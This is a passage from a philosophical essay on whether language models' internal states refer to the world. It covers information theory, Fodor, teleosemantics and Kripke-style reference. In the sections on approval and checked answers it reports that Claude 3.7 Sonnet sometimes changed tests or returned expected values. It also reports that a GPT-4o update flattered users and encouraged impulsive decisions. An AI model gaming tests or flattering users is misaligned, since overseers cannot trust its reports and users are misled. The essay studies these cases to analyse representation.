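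Now suppose that half of all towns have stations, that the gazetteer is right about 90 per cent of them, and that the model's state matches the gazetteer 95 per cent of the time, whatever the truth. Out of 1,000 towns, the gazetteer is right about 900, and the state agrees with it on 855 of those. Of the 100 towns it gets wrong, the state departs from it on 5 and is right by accident. The state therefore matches the facts for 860 towns:

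0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86

We can also measure this in bits, where one bit is what you learn from the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. If two such answers match with probability p, one carries this much information about the other:

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The state carries roughly 0.71 bit of information about the gazetteer's entry, and the entry carries 0.53 bit about the station, but the state carries only 0.42 bit about the station. These figures also illustrate Dretske's worry about copying, because both links reach 90 per cent but the whole chain doesn't.

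The state was bound to carry less information about the station. According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, if one thing affects another only through an intermediary, the last link can't carry more information about the first than the intermediary does, or more than it carries about the intermediary:

I(fact; state) ≤ I(fact; text) and I(fact; state) ≤ I(text; state)

The text also screens off the fact from the state, which means that once we know the text, the state tells us nothing more about the fact:

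P(fact | text, state) = P(fact | text)

If the gazetteer lists a station, there is a 90 per cent chance that the town has one, and learning the model's state does not change that chance.

This raises the distality problem, or distance problem, of whether the state is about the station or the text. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) similarly asks whether models trained on text alone can represent anything, and what they would represent. Dretske's notion of information doesn't settle the matter, because one piece of information can be nested in another. If the sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing, and the ringing carries the information that someone is pressing the button, then the sound carries both.

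An experiment with the board game Othello shows how closely a text and what it describes can be tied together. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues trained a model only on lists of moves, and that probes could then read the contents of each square from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But the moves determine the position, so a powerful enough probe might extract only the moves from the activations and compute the position from them. Interventions on the activations suggested that the model does use the board position. Even so, that position is also a fact about the list of moves.

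The fact that a state carries more information about the text than about the things the text describes does not show that the state is about the text. A layer of activations carries at least as much information about the layer before it as about the text, so by the same reasoning the state would be about other activations. Nor could a person have a thought about a cow, since the person's brain state carries more information about nearer causes than about the cow.

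A better argument that the state is about the text is that when the gazetteer and the facts disagree, the state matches the gazetteer 95 times out of 100. But the answers of a person who had memorised the gazetteer would match it too, and we would say that this person had some false beliefs about stations rather than true beliefs about a book.

Models also learn from more than one source. Suppose a state follows the majority of three gazetteers that are each right 90 per cent of the time and make their errors independently. The state will match the facts 97 per cent of the time but any one gazetteer only 91 per cent of the time. It carries about 0.82 bit about the station and 0.56 bit about each gazetteer. The data processing inequality still holds, because the state carries a full bit about the three gazetteers together, but the text is no longer obviously the simpler candidate for what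 the state is about.

### The retina in between

When Anna sees a cow, light from the cow forms images on her retinas, and these images affect her brain. The images screen off the cow just as the gazetteer screens off the station. Given the full pattern of light on her retinas, the cow makes no further difference to what her visual system does. If screening off showed that a model's states are only about text, it would also show that seeing a cow makes Anna think only about her retinas. But she can think about cows, so the argument must be wrong in both cases.

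Text and retinal images still play different roles. Anna can walk around the cow, touch it and hear it, while a text-only model can't check a gazetteer by visiting the town. The model also learns to predict text in pretraining and produces text as output, whereas Anna was never trained to predict her retinal images or asked to produce them. It is therefore more plausible that a model's states are about text than that Anna's are about her retinal images.

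### Does Fodor's condition favour the text or the world?

The argument that the state is about text adapts one that philosophers have made about perception. If people started using the word "station" for bus stops tomorrow and the model stayed the same, railway stations would no longer affect the model's state through new text, but sentences of the old kind still would. If the model instead stopped responding to those sentences, railway stations would also lose their influence on the state. The connection from stations to the state therefore depends on the connection from text to the state, but not the reverse, so by Fodor's test the state is about text.

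*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) reaches a similar view by another route, describing a model's internal states as encodings of the statistical structure of its training text. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, argues that language models represent a class of appropriate linguistic production rather than representing the world directly. But his claim is about whole models, and a model that represents language could still have internal states about something else.

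Robert Rupert's 1999 theory also seems to imply that a text-only model's states refer to text. He proposed that a basic concept of a natural kind refers to whichever kind is most efficient at triggering it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that for a small child, the question "What animal goes 'oink, oink'?" may trigger thoughts of pigs more reliably than pigs do. If sentences count as a kind, the child's concept would refer to the question. A text-only model is a more extreme case, because pigs trigger its states only through words.

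The case that the state is about stations, rather than text about them, starts from the fact that no single kind of text is essential. The model could learn about a station from a gazetteer, a timetable or a complaint about a late train, and if one of these routes disappeared, stations would still affect the state through the others. Goldstein and Levinstein describe research on one of Anthropic's models in which the same internal features responded to the same concept in English, French and Chinese. But each kind of text has its effect only because the people who wrote it were generally responding to stations. If the word "station" had been scattered through the text at random, the model would not have learned to connect it with timetables and late trains. The effect of each kind of text therefore depends on the effect of stations, which doesn't depend on any one kind of text. False reports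 also have their effect only because true ones do, which is how Fodor thought error should work.

This argument has two weaknesses. First, it relies on how the model was trained, whereas Fodor's third condition requires the dependence to hold now. Second, it works only if we take kinds of text one at a time. If we treat them all as a single cause, then stations' ability to cause the state does depend on that cause. But someone who defends the view that the state is about text has to explain what all these kinds of text have in common. It can't be that all the sentences mean there is a station, because a state that represented this would already have to represent stations. It would have to be some statistical pattern in the words.

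The same choices arise for perception. If we treat all the retinal images of cows as one cause, then by Fodor's test COW is about retinal images. If we treat each image as a separate cause and keep his third condition, then no connection is fundamental and COW has no content, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Fodor thought his theory avoided such results, but Adams and Aizawa dispute his reasons in *Fodor's Asymmetric Causal Dependency Theory and Proximal Projections* (1997).

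Fodor's condition therefore can't show that people think about the world while text-only models represent only text. Applied strictly, it doesn't allow even people to have thoughts about cows. A looser version does allow this, but it also favours treating the model's states as being about the world rather than text. A causal theorist who wants to distinguish people from text-only models needs something more, such as the fact that our visual system's evolved function is to detect animals rather than patterns of light.

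## The view that content comes from what a state was selected to do

A damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it no longer can. Teleosemantics explains mistakes in a similar way. A state misrepresents when it has the function of matching the world in a certain way but fails to do so. Teleosemantic theories differ widely, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), they all derive the standards of correctness for mental states from functions like those that biologists attribute to organs. To apply such a theory to a language model, we have to ask what functions training has given its internal states.

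### Functions and where they come from

Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that the function of X is Z if Z results from X's being there and X is there because it does Z. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a problem case for this formula. A man grips an electrified pole, and the current stops him from letting go. His grip meets Wright's conditions, because it lets the current flow and continues because the current flows, but conducting electricity isn't the grip's function.

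Most teleosemanticists therefore require a process of selection. In 1991 Karen Neander defined an organ's function as whatever earlier organs of that type did that helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and that led natural selection to favour the genes behind the organ. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. Some theorists tie functions to recent selection, because functions can change. A penguin's flippers, for example, descend from limbs that were once for flying.

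Functions could also come from processes other than evolution. David Papineau appeals to learning and Dretske, in his later work, to conditioning. Justin Garson would count any process that keeps some variants and drops others as a source of functions, even if none of the variants reproduces. However, if the theory is to explain where content originally comes from, the process can't depend on the content of anyone's intentions.

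### A frog that snaps at pellets

In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that certain nerve fibres from a frog's eye fire when a small dark object moves through the frog's field of view. In a pond the object is usually an insect, and the frog snaps at it. A frog will also snap at a pellet thrown past it, and it will starve among dead flies because they don't move.

Ruth Millikan works out what the fibres' signal represents by distinguishing the producer of a signal from its consumer. The chapter *Teleosemantics* illustrates this with monkeys that respond to a leopard alarm by running up trees, to an eagle alarm by looking up and to a snake alarm by looking down. A call's truth condition is the situation in which the listeners' response would help them survive. In the frog, the consumer is the mechanism that shoots out the tongue. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when there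 was food in front of them, so the signal means that food is there, and it is false when a pellet triggers it. The signal would mean the same thing in a pond where most small dark things were inedible, as long as occasional meals explained why frogs still snap.

Neander looks instead at the system that produces the signal. The frog's visual system can detect small, dark, moving things, and detecting them helped earlier frogs to eat. The system's function is to respond to such things, so the signal is accurate even when the moving thing is a pellet that is bad for the frog to eat. The signal would be wrong if a damaged cell fired when nothing was moving. Neander argues that the signal is about the object, not the pattern of light on the retina, because the visual system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the reverse.

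Nicholas Shea's 2018 book starts from what he calls task functions. A system has a task function if it produces some outcome in varied circumstances, and if natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival has stabilised this behaviour. A state represents the condition whose correlation with it most directly explains how the system achieves the outcome. Shea also allows some representations to work by sharing a structure with what they represent. For the frog, the outcome is getting food, so his theory plausibly gives the same answer as Millikan's, although unlike her he requires the signal to carry information about food. *The Concept of Representation in ML* presents his theory as a response to the problem of Swampman, an accidental duplicate of a person with no evolutionary history.

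| Account | What the signal represents | When a pellet passes | An example of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Food in front of the frog | False | Snapping at a pellet |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | True | A damaged cell firing when nothing moves |
| Shea | Something edible within reach | False | Snapping at a pellet |

Neander's answer fits the way neuroscientists explain frogs' behavior, including why frogs starve when surrounded by dead flies. Millikan's better fits the idea that a frog with a stomach full of pellets has made a mistake. We may not need to choose between them to understand frogs, but the choice matters for a language model, because its states respond only to text even if its users need the truth.

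### Whether training is a kind of selection

Pretraining changes a single network, whereas natural selection works on a population in which some frogs leave more offspring than others. But the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to improve its predictions, so the network has its final connections because of what they contributed to prediction.

Neander's 1991 definition doesn't cover this, because it mentions genes and ancestors. But it was meant for physiology, and it doesn't cover what a person learns either. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for thinking about tax returns, so a teleosemantic theory can explain our concept of a tax return only if it allows functions that come from learning. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that it is unclear whether networks undergo the right kind of selection, but they point out that on Shea's theory learning may be enough.

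Pretraining also meets the requirement about intentions better than one might expect, because although people chose the algorithm and wrote the text, nobody decides what a particular weight should do. It is harder to determine what the process selects for.

### What predicting the next token selects for

Patrick Butlin argued in *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021) that language models such as GPT-3 perform only linguistic tasks and therefore can't represent the concrete objects and properties that people use language to describe. In teleosemantic terms, a state's content depends on the task training shaped it to perform. A pretrained model's task is to predict the next token, and its success depends only on the text, so its states are about text.

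The frog's state could represent food or anything small, dark and moving. A pellet fits only the second description, and frogs that ate only pellets would have died out. Pretraining, by contrast, rewards a network as much for predicting a false sentence as for predicting a true one. If we treat the network's later layers as consumers of the states that earlier layers produce, those consumers' success depended on predicting the right token. Millikan's theory then seems to support Butlin.

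Neander's account seems to support him too. The frog responds to light on its retina as a means of responding to objects. If a pretrained model tracks Canberra at all, it does so as a means of predicting text, which reverses means and end.

But the parts of a system can have functions that differ from the function of the whole. A heart valve stops blood from flowing backwards, while the heart as a whole pumps blood. Cells in our visual system represent edges, even though they do so to help us recognise objects. So even if the model's function is to predict text, one of its states could have the function of tracking something in the world that makes the text predictable. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that this happens in models trained on lists of board-game moves, as in the Othello experiment, because tracking the board helps to predict the next legal move.

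Ordinary text is messier than a list of legal moves, but it can also favour tracking something beyond the words. Suppose that 70 per cent of the passages naming Australia's capital come from informed writers, who always put "Canberra", and 30 per cent from careless writers, who put "Canberra" and "Sydney" equally often. A network that knows only the overall frequencies will give "Canberra" a probability of 0.85, and its average penalty will be

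−(0.85 ln 0.85 + 0.15 ln 0.15) ≈ 0.42

A network that can identify the kind of writer from the context has no penalty on the informed passages and a penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, on the others. Its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.69 ≈ 0.21, which is half as much. Training therefore favours a network that separates a writer's reliability from the city that reliable writers name.

Pretraining alone gives no strong reason to think the state in the Canberra example has the content "Canberra is the capital" rather than "informed writers call Canberra the capital." The state tracks what informed people say, which matches the facts on most subjects, but if every informed writer made the same mistake, the state would reflect that mistake. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* takes the stricter view that a pretrained model's activations represent only statistics about which words occur together. The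 state in the example tracks something more specific than those statistics.

Butlin thought that chatbots were better candidates than pure language models, because they may perform tasks that concern the non-linguistic world. If a chatbot is supposed to book a restaurant table and the guests arrive to find no reservation, it has failed, however probable its sentences were.

### How post-training could change what a state is for

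In their paper on the vector grounding problem, published in its final version in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's states can be about the world if they carry information about it and a history of selection has given them the function of carrying that information.

They reach these conditions by distinguishing five kinds of grounding and asking which is at issue. Two are the link to perception and movement and the link to the thing a state refers to. In relational grounding, a word gets its meaning from its connections to other words, as "bachelor" does from "unmarried" and "male". In communicative grounding, two people in a conversation make sure they understand each other, for instance by asking for a sentence to be repeated. In epistemic grounding, a system connects words to a store of facts, as the medical program MYCIN did when it looked up symptoms in its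 database of rules.

All of these except reference link one representation to another. If the word "football" is linked to a memory of kicking, we still have to explain what makes the memory about kicking. People who share an understanding of a word must already have thoughts about something, and database entries need content before they can pass any on. A network of related words has a further problem, because many different networks are internally coherent and something has to pick out the one that fits our world. Only a link from a representation to the thing itself explains how symbols come to be about anything, which was Harnad's question.

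Coelho Mollo and Millière think the informational condition is fairly easy to meet, since a language model is one more link in the chain of testimony that lets people think about things they have never encountered. Their argument about selection relies mainly on post-training. Developers usually train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people rank answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score well. If raters look for honesty, an answer that names the wrong capital of Australia should score worse than "Canberra" because Canberra is the capital, not because of how often words occur together. An internal state that helps the model answer correctly will tend to persist through this training because of the information it carries, and so it acquires the function of carrying that information.

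They distinguish two levels of function. The model's proximate function is still to predict the next token, and its ultimate function is to do something with those predictions, such as state facts. This restores the order that Neander found in the frog, since producing the right text is now a means of getting something right about the world. Williams makes a similar distinction. Both stages of training tend to discourage nonsensical or false answers, but only post-training with human feedback discourages them because they are nonsensical or false.

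On this view, a model doesn't have to be reliable for its states to have content. Prey animals often flee when there is no predator, since fleeing needlessly does less harm than failing to flee from a real one, and their alarm states still represent predators. Similarly, a model that sometimes makes things up can have states whose function is to track facts.

On Millikan's theory, a new item can inherit a function from the mechanism that produced it. This offers a reply to the objection that post-training covers very little of what a model has learned. Perhaps no rater ever saw a question about Canberra, so no one rewarded the model's state for being right about it. But if raters rewarded true answers about Paris and Nairobi, and the same mechanism for recalling capitals produced all three answers, then the answer about Canberra also has the function of being true. Researchers could look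 for such a mechanism by intervening on the model.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can supply a standard of correctness without any change to the weights. They describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples of colour names and their numerical codes, then asked it for the codes of other colours. Each question had a right answer, and the model often came close. But nothing in the model was kept or lost because of how well it answered, so it is hard to see how this could be a history of selection. This suggestion is weaker than Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument from human feedback, and they present it more cautiously.

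Even if the whole argument succeeds, it shows only that a language model's states have content, not that the model has beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that language models know or understand anything.

### Why images and a body are not what matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a hypothetical implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person sees, hears and does from birth. A network trained on recordings from millions of people would learn to predict the next few seconds of someone's experience. Its internal state for "apple" would be richly linked to how apples look and to the movements of biting them. Like a text-only model, though, it would have learned only to continue records that people left behind. The recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, but that is a difference of degree.

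Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore conclude that images aren't enough for reference. Their example is CLIP, a network rewarded during training for matching images with the right captions. They see no obvious way for this training to give CLIP a function that concerns dogs rather than pictures of dogs. They also argue that a body isn't enough, using a system called SayCan, in which a language model turns an instruction such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot's success or failure doesn't change the language model. They contrast SayCan with a simulated agent, built by Hill and colleagues, that learned the names of unfamiliar objects. The agent was rewarded for picking up the object that the instruction named, so training selected its states for tracking objects in its virtual world.

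If post-training can give a text-only model states that are about the world, then a model doesn't need images or a body to have such states. Today's leading models have been trained on images and post-trained on human judgments, and on this account the judgments matter more than the images.

The verdict on CLIP is too harsh if the argument about board games works. Tracking the board helps a model predict moves because the board determines which moves are legal, and tracking dogs similarly helps CLIP match captions because dogs are what the photographers and caption writers were looking at. Anyone who accepts that prediction selects for tracking a board should take seriously the idea that matching selects for tracking dogs. The claim that images don't automatically confer reference survives this objection, since reference still depends on what training selected for.

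Newer robot systems are clearer cases than SayCan. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series, whose training combines images and language with the robot's movements. At least some of these systems' internal states persist because they help the robot change the world in a certain way. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that the content of an AI system's states may not correspond to any human concept, because its training rewards such different things. If so, a model could have states with content without having our concept of a capital city.

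### When approval and truth come apart

The argument from post-training assumes that raters reward true answers because they are true. But a rater can reward only what looks true, or what is pleasant to read. A common way to train the reward model is to give each answer a score r and assume that

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose raters compare 100 pairs of answers, each with one that is false but flattering and one that is true but unwelcome, and they prefer the flattering answer in 60 pairs. The reward model will learn to score flattering answers higher by about ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41, and training will push the language model towards flattery. Whether an answer is true affects training only through the raters' choices.

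Something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more eager to please. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company later said it had combined several changes that each looked helpful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping this tendency in check. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but standard evaluations and small trials with users looked good, and none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release specifically measured excessive agreement.

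GPT-4o may still have had states about the world in this case. A model that agrees with its users has to track what they think, and what a user thinks is a fact about the world beyond the text. If approval selected for a state because it tracked the user's opinion, teleosemantics implies that the state is about that opinion. But that state can't serve as the model's belief about whether the user's business plan will work. The case also covers only one kind of feedback. OpenAI's account suggests that another reward signal had been counteracting it, and a user's thumbs-up differs from the approval of a rater instructed to check the facts. We therefore have to ask what was rewarded in each subject. Raters can easily look up the capital of Australia, so approval and truth seldom diverge there. They diverge much more often on whether a poem is good or a divorce is wise.

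Careful raters also make honest mistakes. If all of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, post-training would reward "Sydney". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* concludes that post-training directs a model's states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their judgments of answers, rather than towards the world. But children also learn much from teachers who are sometimes wrong. A child who is praised for repeating a teacher's mistaken belief that Sydney is the capital has a false belief about Australia, not a true one about the teacher. A defender of the stricter view can reply that children also get feedback from the world. They bump into tables, and a child who travelled to Sydney to see Parliament would find that it isn't there. A text-only model gets no such feedback, so the comparison with children supports the claim that it has beliefs about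 the world less than it first seems to.

Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, maintains that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. One reason to think so is that post-training links a model to the world through raters who already have thoughts about the world. If functions must come from a process that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions, functions that come from raters seem to give a model only derived content. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that the model's dependence on people explains how its states came to have content, but that this content doesn't depend on how people interpret those states.

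Sheepdogs support this answer. Shepherds chose which dogs to breed with sheep in mind, but the shepherds' interpretation isn't the only thing that makes a sheepdog's perception of a sheep about sheep. The requirement about intentions applies to a theory of where content first came from, but need not apply to every later case. Still, dogs had eyes and interests of their own before anyone bred them, and a language model has no such starting point.

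### Answers that a computer can check

For some tasks, developers can replace the rater with a program. They run the model's code against a set of tests, or pass its mathematical proof to software that checks every step. The reward then doesn't depend on whether anyone likes the answer. A sceptic can say that the model still learns only to pass the check.

The strength of this objection depends on how easily a model can pass the check without getting the answer right. If a model has to write a function that sorts any list, and the developers test the function on only five lists, the model can pass by storing the five correct outputs. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally returned the values a test expected, or changed the test, instead of solving the general problem. Training that rewarded such tricks selected for states that track the test. But if the tests were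 varied enough that only a working program could pass, training selected for states that track what the program does when a computer runs it, which is a fact about the world, even if a narrow one.

Formal proofs leave much less room for tricks. If the checking software has no bugs and the developers have stated the theorem correctly, a proof that passes is valid. A state that helps the model pass does so by helping it work out what follows from what. This is probably the best case for saying that training selects for truth, but it applies only to mathematics.

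No program can check by calculation that Canberra is the capital of Australia. Developers can compare the model's answer with a stored one, but a person had to supply the stored answer, so the check is only as reliable as that person's knowledge. Checked answers therefore extend the argument to code and proofs but add little to the case for beliefs about cities.

### Meaning as what a symbol was optimised to reflect

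In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed a version of teleosemantics in which a symbol means whatever it has been optimised to reflect accurately. Part of the appeal is that this explains why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. Information can't explain this, because the map and the territory carry the same amount of information about each other. The difference is that the mapmaker changed the map, not the territory, to make them match.

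Demski's version also separates what a remark means from what it suggests. If someone says "your hair is a mess" simply to report what they see, the listener may infer dislike, or a friendship close enough for teasing. But the speaker chose the words to fit the state of the hair, so the remark means that the hair is messy.

Demski and Millikan agree that correlation isn't enough to give a state content, and that the state must also have a history of being shaped towards some end. They disagree about what that end is. In Millikan's theory a signal has to help its consumer, which it can do even if it is wrong most of the time. For example, a rabbit might bolt at every rustle when only one rustle in fifty is a fox. Bolting helped the rabbit's ancestors because it saved them from the fox, so for Millikan the state that triggers it means danger. It is less clear what Demski should say, since evolution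 tuned the state to keep rabbits alive, even though this produced many false alarms.

His version also covers optimisation by a person who chooses words deliberately, so the explanation includes thoughts that already have content. This is not a problem for a theory of language, but a theory of where content first comes from needs cases in which no mind does the optimising, and Millikan starts from those cases.

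Because Demski emphasizes accuracy, his account is stricter about a model that learned to please. If training shaped a sentence to win approval and not to fit the facts, on his view the sentence doesn't mean what it appears to mean, at least as the model's own statement. He raises the same worry about any agent that chooses its words only for their effects, though he thinks such agents can still aim at accuracy when they cooperate. For Millikan, a sentence's meaning depends on which conditions made it useful to those who relied on it. People who ask a model about Canberra generally need the truth, even if they also enjoy agreement.

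## The view that reference is inherited from a community of speakers

Most people who talk about Aristotle know him only from books, and what they know may be sketchy or wrong, yet their word "Aristotle" still refers to him. Fodor's theory doesn't apply directly to such names, and a teleosemanticist would have to find a history of selection that covers each of them. Externalists about reference have a simpler explanation. They hold that speakers inherit a name's reference from the people they learned the name from. A language model also learned its names from people, so if the externalists are right, its word "Canberra" might refer to the city regardless of what training selected the model's states to do.

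### Names, trees and arthritis

Many philosophers once thought that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions speakers associate with it. In Searle's 1958 version, "Aristotle" refers to whoever has enough of a set of features, such as having taught Alexander and written the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Saul Kripke attacked this view in lectures that became the book *Naming and Necessity*, with examples of speakers who know too little about a name's bearer or are mistaken about him. Many people know only that Cicero was a famous Roman orator. Other Romans fit that description, but these people still refer to Cicero when they use his name. Someone whose only belief about Einstein is that he invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein, not a true one about whoever did invent it.

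Kripke proposed that names refer through chains of speakers. Parents name a baby and use the name with friends, who use it with others. A speaker far down the chain refers to the person the parents named, even if she has forgotten where she heard the name. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, stresses that Kripke offered this as a picture, not a theory with exact conditions.

Hilary Putnam made a similar case for words like "water" in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers and taps is a substance he called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750 nobody could have told the two liquids apart. A person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth could have been in the same internal state when they said "water", but the first was talking about H₂O and the second about XYZ. Putnam also admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. His concept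 of each was just a large deciduous tree, yet his word "elm" referred only to elms, because he relied on other speakers who could tell the difference.

We can adapt Twin Earth to language models. Suppose writers on the two planets had produced exactly the same texts by 1750, and engineers later trained a model on each set, with the same settings and the same random numbers. The two models would have identical weights. If Putnam is right, "water" could still refer to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, and nobody could tell which was which by examining the weights.

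Tyler Burge extended this reasoning to beliefs in 1979. He imagines a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that it is in his wrists. The man comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh and tells his doctor, who explains that arthritis affects only joints. He accepts the correction. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same sensations and history, in a community that uses "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh. There, the man has no beliefs about arthritis, because the word he thinks with stands for something else, and what he tells the doctor may be true. Only other people's use of the word has changed, so the content of his beliefs must depend partly on how they use it.

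Burge's patient accepts a doctor's correction because he uses "arthritis" for whatever doctors use it for. A chat model also tends to accept corrections from users, but a model trained to please may do so just as readily when the user is wrong. Deference to a community, in Burge's sense, means giving more weight to people who know the subject, which such a model would not be doing.

### How a model might join the chain

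Suppose Lucy, who has never heard of the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She tells her teacher. What she says is false, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but it is a false statement about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use this example to explain an argument that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen made in 2024:

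1. A speaker can refer to something she knows almost nothing about if she got the word from people who already used it for that thing.
2. The words in a model's training text have histories of this kind, because people wrote them to refer to things.
3. The model got its words from that text.
4. So if the model is part of the linguistic community, its words refer to the same things.

This reply to Bender and Koller differs from the reply that text carries evidence about the world. The octopus in their thought experiment had to work out from form alone what "bear" refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen think that a model doesn't have to work this out, because the word already referred to bears when the model acquired it. By contrast, an ant that happened to trace "bear" in the sand would have no connection to anyone's use of the word.

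The argument also makes errors easy to explain, at least for words. If a model outputs "Sydney is the capital of Australia", the name refers to Sydney and the sentence is false. This holds even if the model has too little information about Sydney to distinguish it from other cities.

The fourth step depends on what it takes to belong to a linguistic community. The people who compile a dictionary belong to one, but the dictionary doesn't. A chat model falls somewhere in between, because it produces new sentences and people answer them.

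Cappelen and Dever had gone further in 2021, arguing that a system can refer without having any attitudes. They compare what a system has stored under a name to a file, and hold that the name refers to the dominant causal source of the file's contents, even if most of those contents are false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad, while a model has only one vector for the name. If a famous boxer is the main source of that vector, the model will refer to the boxer even when it tells another Muhammad his credit score. But the model has only one vector for the name at the start of processing, and a sentence about boxing and a sentence about a credit score can lead to quite different ones. Cappelen and Dever would still have to say which of these vectors counts as a file.

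### Whether a speaker must intend to keep the reference

Kripke added a condition that may exclude language models. A person who learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the speaker she heard it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she isn't using it to refer to the emperor. It is unclear whether a language model can have such an intention.

Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the required intention can't be very demanding, since many people couldn't say they have it. It may be no more than a general intention to take part in a linguistic community. They admit that they have no clear argument that models can have even this intention, but they see none against it either.

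Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a model's design can replace the intention that keeps people's later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Developers build models to pick up words from text and go on using them in the same way, which has the same effect without any mental state.

Wheeler thinks that Koch has misunderstood how training works. He thinks the text serves only as data about which words follow which, and that whether its writers were referring to anything makes no difference to the process. He compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the fact that Kant was expressing thoughts is irrelevant. Part of his evidence is ChatGPT's own description of how it works, which he trusts because it draws on published accounts, not because he thinks the system can introspect. But training a language model produces something that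 goes on to use the words, and counting "and" does not. Koch's view requires only that later uses follow earlier ones, and a process that takes no account of reference could still have that result.

The aardvark is a useful test of Koch's proposal. If a user tells a chat model that her aardvark is called Napoleon and then asks for feeding advice, the model will normally write about the aardvark, not the emperor. The model therefore follows the use established in the conversation, even if another is more common in its training text. This is much of the role that intention plays in Kripke's account.

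Wheeler also thinks that a model's words refer, but he attributes this to its designers' intentions. He and his son, both called Samuel, share an email account, and each gets automatic messages from Bank of America. "Samuel" in such a message refers to one of them and not the other, although nobody at the bank had either man in mind. A thermostat that displays 70.3 degrees Fahrenheit can state a truth because its makers built it to do so, and developers similarly designed ChatGPT to give true answers. A duplicate of ChatGPT that arose by accident, without designers or training on human writing, would say nothing true or false.

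Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a problem for any view that relies on the designers' intentions. Suppose one team builds a model to measure how probable sentences are, and another builds the same model as a chatbot. It would be odd if only the chatbot's sentences meant anything. Designers' intentions are also too general to explain which Samuel a message refers to. In the bank's case, the form the customer filled in determines which Samuel is meant. For a language model, the link to a particular Samuel must come from the training text or the conversation, which is similar to Koch's view.

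Pepp (2025), in *Reference without intentions in large language models*, rejects Kripke's condition altogether. According to Millière and Buckner, she appeals to children's use of language and to cases in which people refer involuntarily, and argues that mechanical repetition can be enough to pass on reference. Someone who lets slip the name of a surprise guest, for instance, refers to the guest involuntarily.

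The aardvark case doesn't refute Pepp's view. The chain breaks there because someone gives the name to a new bearer. Perhaps speakers keep a name's reference by default, and only a new naming changes it. A less welcome consequence of her view is that a parrot trained to say "Canberra" seems to refer to Canberra. But that is hard to accept only if referring to something requires having a thought about it. If a recording of the word can refer to the city, perhaps a parrot's squawk can too.

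Emma Borg's view, as Millière and Buckner describe it, fits this reading. She holds that the words in a model's sentences have their standard meanings in the language, through deference to the community. She also holds that the model lacks original intentionality, and that agency and conscious understanding require it. On her account, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" means the same in a model's reply as in an atlas, but this shared meaning is no evidence either way about whether the model understands the sentence.

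### The argument that a model's outputs mean nothing

Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that a model's sentences have even this much meaning. They argue as follows:

1. Any string of words could have many different meanings, and nothing in the string itself settles which one it has.
2. To settle this, a speaker needs certain intentions and certain beliefs about what the words mean.
3. A language model has no such intentions or beliefs.
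4. So its outputs have no meaning.

They support the second premise with ambiguous sentences. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they naturally think she means the cricket bat. Yet most people would judge that what she said was false, because she was talking about an animal. In another example, "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and they could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall", said of a five-year-old boy who is 130 cm tall, may be true if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds and false if she is comparing him with people in general.

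They extend the point to words that aren't ambiguous. The sounds and letters of English could have belonged to countless other languages, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions. This doesn't require a conscious decision. Having concepts that correspond to the meanings of "bat" is enough for Sita to have an implicit belief about what the word means. Her implicit intention to talk about the animal consists in her thought about the animal explaining what she says.

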